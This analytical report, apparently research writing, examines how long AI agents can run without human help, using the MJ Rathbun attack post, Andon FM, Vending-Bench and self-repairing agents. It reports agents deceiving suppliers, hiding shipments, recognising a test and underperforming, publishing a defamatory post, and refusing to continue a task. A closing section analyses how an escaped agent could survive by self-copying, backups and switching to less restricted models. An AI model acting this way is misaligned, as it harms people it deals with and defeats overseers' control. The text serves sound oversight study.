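| When | What the operator wrote | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely | "what code did you fix?" | Re-prompting, with almost no guidance |
| When the agent reported a comment on its code | "you respond, dont ask me" | Re-prompting that declined to give an approval |
| After the attack drew criticism | "you should act more professional" | Re-prompting, too late to prevent the post |

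The second message matters most because the agent was bringing comments to its operator, who told it to deal with them alone. The agent therefore had so much freedom partly because its operator kept refusing to supervise it.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A "not" is presumably missing from the operator's sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", since the rest of the message makes no sense otherwise.

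The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It begins by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down or let humans or AI intimidate it. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest that a person wrote them, and others read more like AI. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, so the agent may have written some of the lines that provoked it. If the operator wrote the line about not standing down, the attack followed fairly naturally from the setup, but the human contribution was smaller if the agent added it. Dated copies of the file would probably show who did.

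Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations on The Shamblog:

- **75%** that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it.
- **20%** that the operator directed it, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5%** that a person wrote it, or had a chatbot write it, and there was no agent.

These odds seem reasonable. The research and long posts came too fast for a person, and the agent's writing differs from the operator's in style and even in the type of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, has good reason to play down their role, and could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. Daniel Feenberg objected in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that outsiders who haven't seen the prompt cannot know that the agent acted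 autonomously.

The case is therefore decent evidence, though not proof, that an agent can publish something striking and harmful that nobody asked for. It fits a weaker version of the suspicion much better, that a person is always behind the agent but not behind each post. The operator supplied the machine, the accounts, at least part of the personality and the permission to publish. The operator could also have easily stepped in at any time, but chose not to and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes this delay as unexplained.

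### What public posts can establish

An outside observer can usually tell whether software is running an account. The other questions get harder the closer they come to upkeep:

| Question | Useful public evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did software publish the posts? | Even timing, replies within seconds, days of activity without a break | Often conclusive when present, but its absence means little |
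| Did a model write the text? | Style, length and speed of writing | Usually a good guess, although a person could have edited the text or picked it from several drafts |
| Did a person request this post? | Links to a product the owner sells, or the owner's own account | Sometimes evidence that a person did, almost never that nobody did |
| Who wrote the standing instructions? | A published personality file | Little without earlier versions |
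| Who paid, repaired and renewed access? | Gaps in posting, outages that required new logins | Very little |

Operators who want to prove they aren't secretly posting have at least one technical option. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes running an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The software generates the password for the agent's X account and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet there and never releases them. Outsiders can check that the code running there matches a public version. This would be much better evidence of who holds the password and key than Ayrey's assurances or Li's statistics. It would not show who wrote the agent's instructions, and someone would still have to pay for the computer.

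MJ Rathbun's operator deleted its virtual machine and server, and its GitHub profile carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The deletion ended the harassment but probably also destroyed the best evidence of how much the operator had steered the agent. Truth Terminal was still posting when the BBC article appeared in October 2025, but its status in late 2026 is unclear.

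Meta bought Moltbook in March, and by May the platform had 2 million posts and more than 200,000 agents with verified human owners, according to Wilson and colleagues. This verified count is far lower than the 1.5 million agents Moltbook once advertised, but it is probably more meaningful. Li's claim that Moltbook "had largely wound down by February 6" was premature.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and OpenClaw is still in active development. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer in Hermes, a competing agent framework. According to the November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, OpenClaw has since replaced its own heartbeat with separate automation jobs, each with its own schedule and instructions, and a new installation starts with one that runs every 30 minutes. An agent with several such jobs could post at very irregular intervals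 with nobody prompting it, so Li's measure would probably misclassify even more agents today than it did in February.

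## What happened when agents were left alone

Andon FM is among the best-documented deployments that ran with little correction from people. Its four radio stations began broadcasting around the clock in December 2025, and Andon Labs described how they had changed in a post on 13 May 2026. The stations stayed on air, but their programming got much worse.

### Five months of radio

Each agent bought songs, planned its schedule, kept the queue full, answered listeners' calls and posts on X, and tracked its own finances. Shimabukuro (2026) calls Andon FM the clearest public demonstration so far of this kind of broadcasting, which seems fair given how much the agents controlled. Andon Labs told the agents to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, adding "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever". That goal included no test for whether an agent had finished or whether the day's show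 was any good.

Andon Labs says the stations had been running for half a year. Its dates for Gemini's station begin on 10 December, so that station had actually run for 154 days, or about 3,700 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro was active for far fewer hours over 19 months in the AI Village. If all four stations started at about the same time, they ran for nearly 14,800 agent-hours in total.

Gemini's station has the most detailed timeline:

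| Date | Model | What changed on air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Gemini 3 Pro | Warm, conversational introductions to songs |
| About 14 December | Gemini 3 Pro | Accounts of mass deaths, followed by ironically chosen pop songs |
| After 17 December | Gemini 3 Flash | Corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration" |
| 6 January | Gemini 3 Flash | First use of the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" |
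| 10 January | Gemini 3 Flash | Catchphrase used 80 times a day |
| 14 January | Gemini 3 Flash | Catchphrase used 229 times a day |
| February | Gemini 3 Flash | Nearly all commentary follows one template |

The agent's broadcasts about disasters were an early sign that it was running out of things to say. In one, it described the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played "Timber", a party song with the line "it's going down". The agent's reasoning shows that it chose the song for that line.

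The later problem was repetition. The agent rotated through eight show names according to the time of day, but used the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off in all of them. About 99% of its commentary sessions followed this template for 84 days. The catchphrase became more common in January, which looks like the drift Qu and colleagues describe, where each use makes the next more likely.

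Grok's station repeated the same line about the weather roughly every three minutes, also for 84 days. At that rate, it would have broadcast the line about 40,000 times.

Barrett Media (2026), a radio trade publication, reports that Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. An automatic message meant to keep it going did not work as intended. A fixed message like this suits an agent that has merely stopped at the end of a task, but not one that has given a reason for stopping, because the message can't respond to the reason. A station manager could have discussed the objection, changed the job or closed the station. Claude's station was still running in May, by then on Claude Opus 4.7.

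The four stations earned only a few hundred dollars combined, according to Barrett Media. A start-up bought the one real sponsorship, a month of advertising on Gemini's station, for $45. If the total was $300, each station earned about $15 a month, probably not enough to cover the cost of its model.

### The help the stations did get

Andon Labs' software prompted the agents constantly, although the company presents the stations as a way to see what AIs think about "when no one is prompting them". During the run, its staff also replaced the model at every station, added web search and moved the agents to a new scaffold.

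The four stations had at least five model changes, two at Gemini's and at least one at each of the others. Web search and the new scaffold, counted once each, bring the total to at least seven interventions, all of them redesigns. Over 14,800 agent-hours, that averages one per 2,100, compared with one steering message per 75 to 300 agent-hours in the AI Village. The average understates how much humans helped, because a redesign usually changes more than a message does.

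The total also leaves out any restarts, repairs to the audio stream and payments for the models. On Gemini's station, one model stopped on 28 April and the next started on 30 April. Staff may have taken the station down to work on it in between, or the dates may be slightly wrong.

One of the swaps may have done harm. Gemini 3 Pro ran its station for only a week before Andon Labs replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. The jargon appeared after that change. Gemini 3 Pro was already struggling for material by its fourth day, so it might have declined just as badly, but nobody tested it for another four months. The station's decline is therefore only partly evidence about an agent left alone, because its operator changed the model early on.

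The template, on the other hand, probably ended when another model replaced Gemini 3 Flash. Counting back 84 days from 28 April gives 3 February, which fits Andon Labs' statement that all the commentary followed the template by February. The catchphrase had appeared 20 days after Gemini 3 Flash arrived, which suggests that it developed gradually in the station's history and didn't come from the change of model alone.

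A new model can learn the old model's habits if it takes over the old model's notes and past broadcasts. To test whether a habit comes from the new model itself or from the history it inherited, an operator could give the model an empty history at one station and the full history at another. Andon Labs changed models, tools and scaffold during the same run, so the timing of those changes can suggest what caused a behavior but not establish it.

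Both repetitive patterns lasted exactly 84 days, which would be unlikely if the two stations had drifted independently. A change that affected both stations, such as the new scaffold, may have ended both patterns, or Andon Labs may have measured them over the same period.

### Staying online and staying competent

Gemini's station stayed online for months after its broadcasts had stopped serving their goal, which was to attract listeners and money. From February, the problem with its programming was that it hardly varied, although Barrett Media writes that the models couldn't maintain consistent programming.

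Most automatic monitoring only checks whether an agent is online. A watchdog would have found nothing to restart at Gemini's station, and a count of repairs would have made the agent look reliable. Noticing the drift required a listener or a program that compared each day's output with the previous day's. A script that counted repeated phrases could have raised an alarm by 10 January, more than three weeks before the template took over.

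The agent could presumably have written such a script itself, since it already monitored its listener figures and managed its own schedule. By the tests used for other interventions, the agent was able to make the missing correction, and its own failing was at least part of the reason one was needed. The station could stay on air without the correction but probably needed it to be worth hearing.

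At the AI Village's usual rate, staff would have sent 12 to 48 steering messages over those 84 days. Andon Labs doesn't mention any comparable effort to steer Gemini or Grok out of their routines. It wanted to see what would develop, and a tedious radio station does little damage, though a shop's operator would have had to act much sooner.

Messages might not have stopped the repetition, since they had mixed results in the Village. Listeners could also reach the radio agents by phone and on X throughout, so the agents weren't cut off from complaints. The better conclusion is that somebody needed to notice the repetition and change something. A reminder might have been enough, but the template seems to have lasted until a redesign.

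### Vending-Bench: a year with no help

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, deliberately leaves out human upkeep. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends early if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay this fee. The instructions state that the company "will not provide any additional help or support".

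The simulation also removes much of the need for help. It automatically adds deliveries to the agent's storage and card payments to its account, and the agent moves goods into the machine with a tool. At the real machines, agents could ask the company for help with ordering and restocking, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A good score therefore shows that a model can manage a small business without advice when the simulation handles the physical work.

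The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), from February 2025, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that went off course. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops, and they rarely recovered. In one simulated run that CBS News later described, the agent gave up on the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily $2 fee, and drafted a complaint to the FBI.

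A person could have stopped many of these collapses with one sentence, such as "the delivery arrives tomorrow". Routine re-prompting plausibly prevents similar failures in real deployments. Each mistake was small, but the agent built on it until it was no longer doing its original job. Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the model's context window filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

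The same model, with the same instructions, could make money in one run and collapse in another. Public deployments such as Project Vend's first month, Andon Market and each Andon FM station are single runs, so a smooth one doesn't show whether the model is reliable or the operator was lucky.

Newer models do much better, though the task has changed since 2025, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from the first version. For example, suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, which makes the task harder. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, which people designed after seeing earlier agents struggle, and these make it easier. The strongest models on Andon Labs' leaderboard use tools at a steady rate through the whole year and show no sign of getting worse. This is good evidence that the best current models can avoid the kind of decline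 seen on the radio, at least in this task.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) also gives the cost of running several models. The last column below subtracts that cost and the $500 the agent started with.

| Model | Average final balance | Model fees per run | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
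| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

If the money had been real, all three would have paid for their own models many times over. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, nearly four times Gemini's total.

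A simulated year in Vending-Bench also contains only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about eight to 16 per simulated day. At its peak rate in January, Gemini's radio station would have used its catchphrase more than 6,000 times in four weeks. Staying coherent through a year of Vending-Bench therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model could stay coherent through a year of continuous broadcasting.

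The benchmark is also limited as a test of agents left alone because they may not believe its scenario is real. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a price elasticity (a measure of how much sales change with price). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks caution only partly explains the poor result. The model might be less cautious in a real shop, so its score may understate how well it could do there.

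### Making money while behaving badly

An agent's balance can rise while the agent fails in other ways. In the September tests, Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made up a figure.

Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and added a policy of hiding duplicate shipments to its notes, where later sessions would find it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports similar behaviour by an earlier model, which invented supplier bids and ignored customers who were owed refunds.

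Unlike the confused agents of 2025, these agents were pursuing their goal effectively. But Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than any of the three. When the agents competed at one location, Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices with its rivals about 30 times and rejected the idea each time, though its predecessor had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

Routine approval might not catch such lies. In an email, "my current supplier charges me $1.00" looks like ordinary bargaining, and a reviewer would have to check the invoices to find that the real price was $1.35. An operator who only approves purchases, as in Project Vend, could miss this for months. Preventing misconduct therefore probably takes more of people's time than preventing a bad order.

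### From simulated to real customers

Andon Labs has since set agents a harder task with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026 the benchmark's page listed 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up. All 15 were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

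New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to call the experiment a failure. Still, the contrast with Vending-Bench is large. The simulated machine already has a location and passing customers, whereas these agents have to find something strangers want and persuade them to buy it. Ten of the 15 businesses had sold nothing. More restarts, reminders and other routine upkeep would not obviously have helped them.

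### Long software runs with a fixed goal

Most other examples of agents working for long stretches without help come from software projects, whose goals are usually easier to check than a radio station's.

In an early public case from February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. It gave the model a basic memory, images of the screen and functions for pressing buttons, and the agent won three of the game's eight badges. On a public stream, it also wandered around one early cave for days. An agent can be stuck in this game for a very long time without needing a rescue, because losing a battle only sends the player back to recover, whereas a shop whose agent was stuck for three days would have to deal with its customers afterwards. The game's goal also stays the same, and each badge is clear evidence of progress.

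OpenAI's 25-hour run of Codex, its coding agent, in early 2026 depended more on written preparation. The agent built a design tool from an empty project without interruption. A person had first written down what to build and divided the work into milestones with checks, so the agent could return to a fixed plan whenever it lost track. These documents partly replaced the reminders a manager would give.

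In January 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used agents to build a much larger project, a browser. According to Fortune (2026), the agents ran uninterrupted for a week "without any human intervention". In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's account of its experiments, Lin reports hundreds of agents working at once on a single project and more than a million lines of code.

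People had put a lot of work into organising those agents. Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title, explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The judge did much the same job as the automatic reviewer in CRUX #2.

Cursor's follow-up post, *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, adds that models failed "in predictable ways" during the browser experiment, so the company built a custom harness to address those failures. If staff built it before the uninterrupted week began, the work was setup for that week, but it was still a redesign within the larger experiment. Fortune's claim could be accurate for the week while omitting the human help that made it possible.

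The number of agents also makes rates hard to compare. Two hundred agents running for a week would accumulate 33,600 agent-hours, more than twice the total for five months of Andon FM, so a single human message in that week would look like a very low rate of intervention. But Cursor's agents had only seven days in which to drift, while one agent working alone would take nearly four years to accumulate the same hours.

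A web browser is difficult to build, but it suits agents working alone because web standards already define what it should do. The standards come with conformance suites, large collections of tests that check whether a browser displays pages correctly. Willison calls these suites "the cheat code" for such a project in remarks reposted by Conffab (2026). Agents can run the tests after each change and return to an earlier version of the code if something breaks. Gemini had no equivalent test for a good joke or an interesting introduction on its radio station, and it could not take back a broadcast.

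The week of uninterrupted work is better evidence that the agents could keep running than that the result was good. When Willison looked at the browser, it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but a tab name was garbled, the buttons lacked their styling and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. He was still impressed, and said his prediction of an AI-built browser by 2029 might have been three years too late. A more sceptical article, summarised in FeedBagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, argues that Cursor implied success without enough evidence. Both reactions are reasonable, because the agents produced a recognisable browser, but a week without human help doesn't guarantee that the code is fit to use.

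## What the agents could have done without help

A log of interventions shows how often people helped an agent, but not how long it would have lasted without them. Estimating that requires a little probability theory and one number that operators rarely measure.

### From a count to a chance of lasting

Suppose problems arise at an average rate of $r$ per hour, and a fraction $f$ of them would end the run if nobody intervened. Fatal problems then arise at a rate of $rf$ per hour, and the chance that an unattended agent lasts $T$ hours is

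$$S(T) = e^{-rfT}$$

The product $rfT$ is the expected number of fatal problems in that time, and the exponential is the chance that there are none. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant throughout the run and that problems are independent, meaning that one problem doesn't change the chance of another.

Suppose an agent runs for 300 hours without a problem. Its true problem rate, $r$, may be close to zero, or it may have been lucky. The 95% upper bound on $r$ is the rate at which an agent would have a 5% chance of running that long without a problem. Solving $e^{-300r} = 0.05$ gives $r \approx 3/300$, or one problem per 100 hours. At that rate, an agent would average about 7.2 problems over 30 days (720 hours).

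| Share of problems that are fatal | Expected fatal problems | Chance of lasting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| Half | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| One in ten | 0.72 | 49% |
| One in 100 | 0.07 | 93% |

At the same problem rate, the agent could be almost certain to fail or very likely to survive, depending on $f$. Halving $r$ helps as much as halving $f$, but $f$ matters more in practice because so little is known about it. An intervention log gives at least a rough idea of $r$, but it usually contains no evidence about $f$, because someone steps in before the agent can recover or fail.

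Without evidence about $f$, an operator would need about 20,500 hours (2.3 years) without a problem to be 95% confident that an agent has at least a 90% chance of lasting 30 days. If other evidence showed that only one problem in ten was fatal, 85 days without a problem would be enough.

The value of $f$ also depends on what counts as ending the run. Gemini's radio station kept broadcasting long after it had stopped being worth hearing, so its problems rarely stopped the broadcast, though they often defeated its purpose. The AI Village had a smaller case in October 2025. According to an AI-written summary from AI Digest, the agents spent the last day of a poverty-reduction goal trying to correct two spaces of indentation in a file. Login failures kept them from uploading the correction to GitHub, and they missed the deadline, then moved on to the next goal. An operator should therefore estimate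 $f$ separately for problems that stop the run and problems that make it fail at its task.

### Whether problems arrive at a steady rate

The constant-rate assumption has been debated for AI agents since Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to test results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. Ord found that success rates fell with task length roughly as if agents had a fixed chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

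He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a newer analysis that uses a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls over time if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which suggests that both become less likely to fail the further they get, and that the effect is stronger for humans.

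That conclusion may not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the remaining tasks are increasingly the easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if no single task gets safer. Under Zhao's model, the estimate of $k$ is only a lower limit, and the failure rate within each task could be rising. Running the same task repeatedly would help tell these cases apart.

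Other evidence suggests that long runs get harder. In Zhao's four experiments, asking two open models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the *first* steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the failure rate rises as a run goes on, and advises companies to plan for shorter runs than a constant rate would imply. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents left to do what they liked became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

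An agent with an even chance of lasting 10 days has a 26% chance of lasting 30 if $k = 0.6$, 12.5% if its failure rate is constant, and 3% if $k = 1.5$. No one has measured $k$ for a shop or a radio station. METR's estimates may not apply, because its tasks end when the agent solves them, while a shop has to open again the next morning.

Faults are also probably not independent. A single outage can cause dozens at once, and a false entry in an agent's notes can cause the same mistake every day. When problems come in clusters, long quiet stretches are common, so 300 trouble-free hours are weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Other problems come at times that can be predicted. Rent is due on a known date, a provider announces when it will retire a model, and a budget runs out at a fairly predictable time. These are better treated as deadlines, because an agent that can't meet one will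 stop at that point, however reliable it was before.

### What is known about the fatal fraction

The closest thing to a measurement of $f$ comes from short computer tasks. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs and found that the agents had recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. The rate was 55% in desktop tasks and 33% on websites. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though one took 78.

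This doesn't mean that $f$ is about a half, because an error can remain without ruining the task. The agents completed 21% of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 60% when they recovered from all of them. A single remaining error therefore seems to do about as much damage as several.

The fraction also seems to depend on which errors an agent has already recovered from. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what worked before. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise if some types of error are always easier to recover from.

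For some faults, $f$ is close to zero. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran on 19 of 23 days under supervisor software, which restarts any part of the system that crashes. The model timed out 714 times and several sub-agents crashed, but none of these faults required a person. If the timeouts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the fraction of them that are fatal is 3/714, or about 0.4%. They probably weren't independent, since one bad hour at a provider can cause many timeouts.

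A single value of $f$ averages over very different problems. The made-up rates below illustrate why that can mislead.

| Problem | Times per 1,000 hours | Share fatal | Fatal problems per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't respond in time | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The scaffold crashes | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| A provider closes an essential account | 1 | All | 1.0 |

About one problem in 630 is fatal here, yet the agent has only a 32% chance of lasting 30 days. Making every crash harmless would raise that to 45%, and making account closures harmless would raise it to 65%. An operator could therefore automate nearly all routine repairs and still need people to keep the agent running.

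### The sceptical case

A sceptic can argue that the public deployments never tested an agent by itself. People kept the agents running with timers, restarts and memory systems. They provided the money, including the AI Village's monthly budget and Andon Market's $100,000. They also handled much of the recovery from failures, by cancelling bad deals, correcting false beliefs and replacing models. Because agents and staff kept the deployments going together for months, the record doesn't show what the agents could have done alone.

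The formula doesn't fully answer this objection, because upkeep also lowers $r$. A rule that someone adds to the prompt in the second week may prevent a problem in the tenth. The log for the tenth week then shows no problem, and a reader may take that as evidence that the agent was working independently. Without staff, the agent would have more problems and less help with them.

Operators also decide which agents keep running, which goals they get and how much risk to take. Anthropic might not have let Claudius sell to its employees if nobody had been available to stop a bad purchase. Claudius's operation could therefore have depended on staff being available even in a week when they did nothing.

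### Testing the reply

Defenders of the deployments can argue that much of this help is weak evidence of the agents' limits. Many interventions dealt with approvals, legal formalities or faults in the experiment. Operators often chose to step in when they could have waited. Software can restart a crashed program, agents can pay people to do what the agents can't, and newer models need less help.

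The point about approvals and formalities is right about skill, but in the iPhone app experiment, Apple's security dialogs would still have blocked an agent without a human to click them. Approvals also prevent trouble. An agent that could email anyone wouldn't have to wait for permission, but it might lose its email account sooner for sending spam.

Duan and colleagues provide good evidence that operators sometimes step in too early. An operator who had intervened after each of the 1,403 errors would have done so unnecessarily at least 725 times, so a high number of interventions can reflect an impatient operator.

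Automation is the best-supported part of the reply. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* ran for tens of hours because software reset them every hour, told them to update their notes five minutes before each reset, and replied "Please don't stop" whenever they tried to finish. The paper predicts that agents will outgrow these measures. *Wink* (2026) describes software that detects when coding agents go wrong and sends them corrections. An AI model judged that 91% recovered after a single correction. Some would have recovered anyway, so this figure overstates the effect, but the example shows that software can do some re-prompting as well as restarts.

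Agents can in principle pay people for help, as Andon Market's hired staff show, but few have earned enough to rely on this. The store was losing money at its last published balance, and so were all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' benchmark with real customers. Agents can at least reduce their costs. Kapoor and colleagues report that the iPhone app agent, while waiting for Apple, began using sub-agents and shorter memory files without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Over 30 days, the lower rate comes to $2,160 instead of $25,200, but the agent had no income to cover either amount.

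The deployments don't show that the agents could have kept running without human help. Software could have replaced a good deal of that help, especially restarts and simple reminders. Money and accounts are harder to replace, because other people or companies have to provide them.

### Better models, better scaffolds or easier goals

Tekofsky writes that the AI Village's agents "needed less and less assistance over time". At least three factors could explain this, and the deployments usually changed all of them at once.

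Better models are clearly part of the answer. Duan and colleagues' figures allow a comparison of two Claude models on largely the same desktop tasks:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of errors not recovered | 54% | 34% |
| Unrecovered errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The newer model made about half as many errors and recovered from more of them, so it had two-thirds fewer unrecovered errors. Both $r$ and $f$ in the formula fell. The software around the models may have differed too, and both models are old by late 2026, but this is much cleaner evidence than results from a shop whose tools, prompts and models all changed in the same months.

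Cursor's custom harness for its browser experiment suggests that scaffolds matter too. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin credits the system with "the vast majority of the commits" (saved changes to the code), a more careful claim than saying it ran for a week without human intervention.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a flaw in the harness or a limit of the model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) calls this a central challenge, because one failed run can mix random errors by the model with real bugs in the software. One method it describes is to compare a run that passed with one that failed under a different version of the harness. A deployment could go further by running the old and new models in both scaffolds, a test that Project Vend lacked.

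The goals may also have become easier to stick to. In 2025, the Village's goals lasted 20 to 80 hours, according to Tekofsky. By June 2026, staff usually set a new goal every Monday, and the Village ran for 20 hours a week, according to Binksmith. Shorter goals give agents less time to drift before staff set a new one. Staff also sometimes let the agents choose their own goals, which leaves little to correct. The schedule could therefore explain some of the decline in steering, although the agents have clearly improved.

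### Agents that repair themselves

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from 2026 of an agent maintaining its own scaffold. It describes Hope, an agent that talks to people by voice, email and social media, and can rewrite the software it runs on. By 6 August, Hope had been running for 161 days and had made 1,085 changes to itself.

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two of its repairs in detail:

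| Fault | Who noticed | What Hope did |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes sent the same message twice | People in public channels | Found the cause and added a check for duplicates |
| Its reviews of its own code kept aborting, apparently because the model was unavailable | Hope | Found that the review material was too long for the model, and rewrote the code that selects it |

The second repair is more impressive because nobody had pointed out the fault and the obvious explanation was wrong. An agent that believed the error message might have waited indefinitely for the model to come back.

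Hope's record also includes 659 recurrences of 40 known types of error, about four a day. If none of these needed human help, the fatal fraction would be very small. But the paper doesn't say how often the operators stepped in, and it mentions at least one operator reset. Hope also had about 3,600 people to talk to, and some of them reported its faults. The paper credits Hope with 94.2% of code changes, so someone or something else presumably made the rest.

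People also built the protections that make self-repair less dangerous. Without them, an agent could introduce a fatal fault while trying to fix a minor one. A panel of other models, which had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts, reviews each change before Hope can adopt it. If an accepted change breaks something, software outside Hope's control can restore an earlier version.

The models cost $110,600 over the 161 days, or about $690 a day, and Hope could not raise the spending limit. Although Hope could repair its own code, it still depended on someone else to pay for the models. Nothing in the paper suggests that it earned this money.

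Other systems do only part of the work. The agent in Springdrift noticed that its activity records were inconsistent and correctly identified the missing step in the software. It also found that its sub-agents could send it messages that looked as if they came from its operator. The agent contributed the diagnosis, and Brady replaced the faulty tool or had it replaced. He chose five such episodes as examples from a log of 494 entries, so they don't show how often the agent's diagnoses were right.

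*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) presents HarnessFix, which traces a failed run to a particular part of the scaffold and repairs that part automatically. The repair comes after the failed run has ended, so it can only help later runs. In *The Long Game* (2026), Li, Anderson and colleagues write that agents can already diagnose faults in live server systems and propose fixes, but each session starts from scratch, so a new agent has to work out the cause again when a fault returns. The researchers are building agents that remember past incidents.

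There is much less evidence of agents repairing their accounts. The iPhone app agent found a key it already had, which is easier than persuading a company to reverse a ban. When GitHub banned some of the AI Village's agents, staff said they were working on it. An agent can test a code repair repeatedly, but it may get only one chance to appeal a ban. The company may also ask for proof of identity that the agent can't provide.

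### An agent outside anyone's control

Deployments are an imperfect guide to how long an escaped agent could last, because some of its circumstances would be easier and others harder.

An escaped agent would need nobody's approval and could choose its own tasks. Claudius had to keep a fridge stocked and Luna has to run a store, but an escaped agent could avoid physical work, customers and leases. It could also spend its time on survival, for example by keeping backups and opening spare accounts before it needed them. The agents in the public deployments had little reason to do this, because their operators had told them to run a shop, host a radio show or raise money.

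Copying itself could help an agent even more. If each copy has a 49% chance of lasting 30 days and the copies fail independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten will last that long. If every problem is fatal, each copy's chance is 0.07%, and the chance that at least one of ten survives is still less than 1%. A group that makes new working copies faster than it loses old ones will grow on average. But the copies may all depend on the same company's model or the same stolen password, and blocking either could stop them all.

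An escaped agent would lose its operator's accounts, money and repairs, along with much of the goodwill that these agents received. Employees at Anthropic told Claudius when it was wrong, viewers told the Village's agents about broken links, and the public reported Hope's double messages. People who realised that an agent was running without authorisation would be less likely to help it, and some would try to shut it down. These opponents would learn from each attempt, so their attempts wouldn't come at a constant rate or be independent of one another, and the agent's past record would be little evidence of how well it could resist them.

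Access to a model may be the most serious difference. An agent that uses a company's model can lose it whenever the company closes the account. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own models could switch to a more capable or less restricted one. Such an agent could also keep running after losing a provider, if it could pay the next one. An agent running its own copy of a model would not depend on a provider but would need suitable hardware.

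The deployments could therefore either overstate or understate how long an escaped agent would last. They are more useful for identifying the kinds of help such an agent would have to replace.

### Measuring what happens without help

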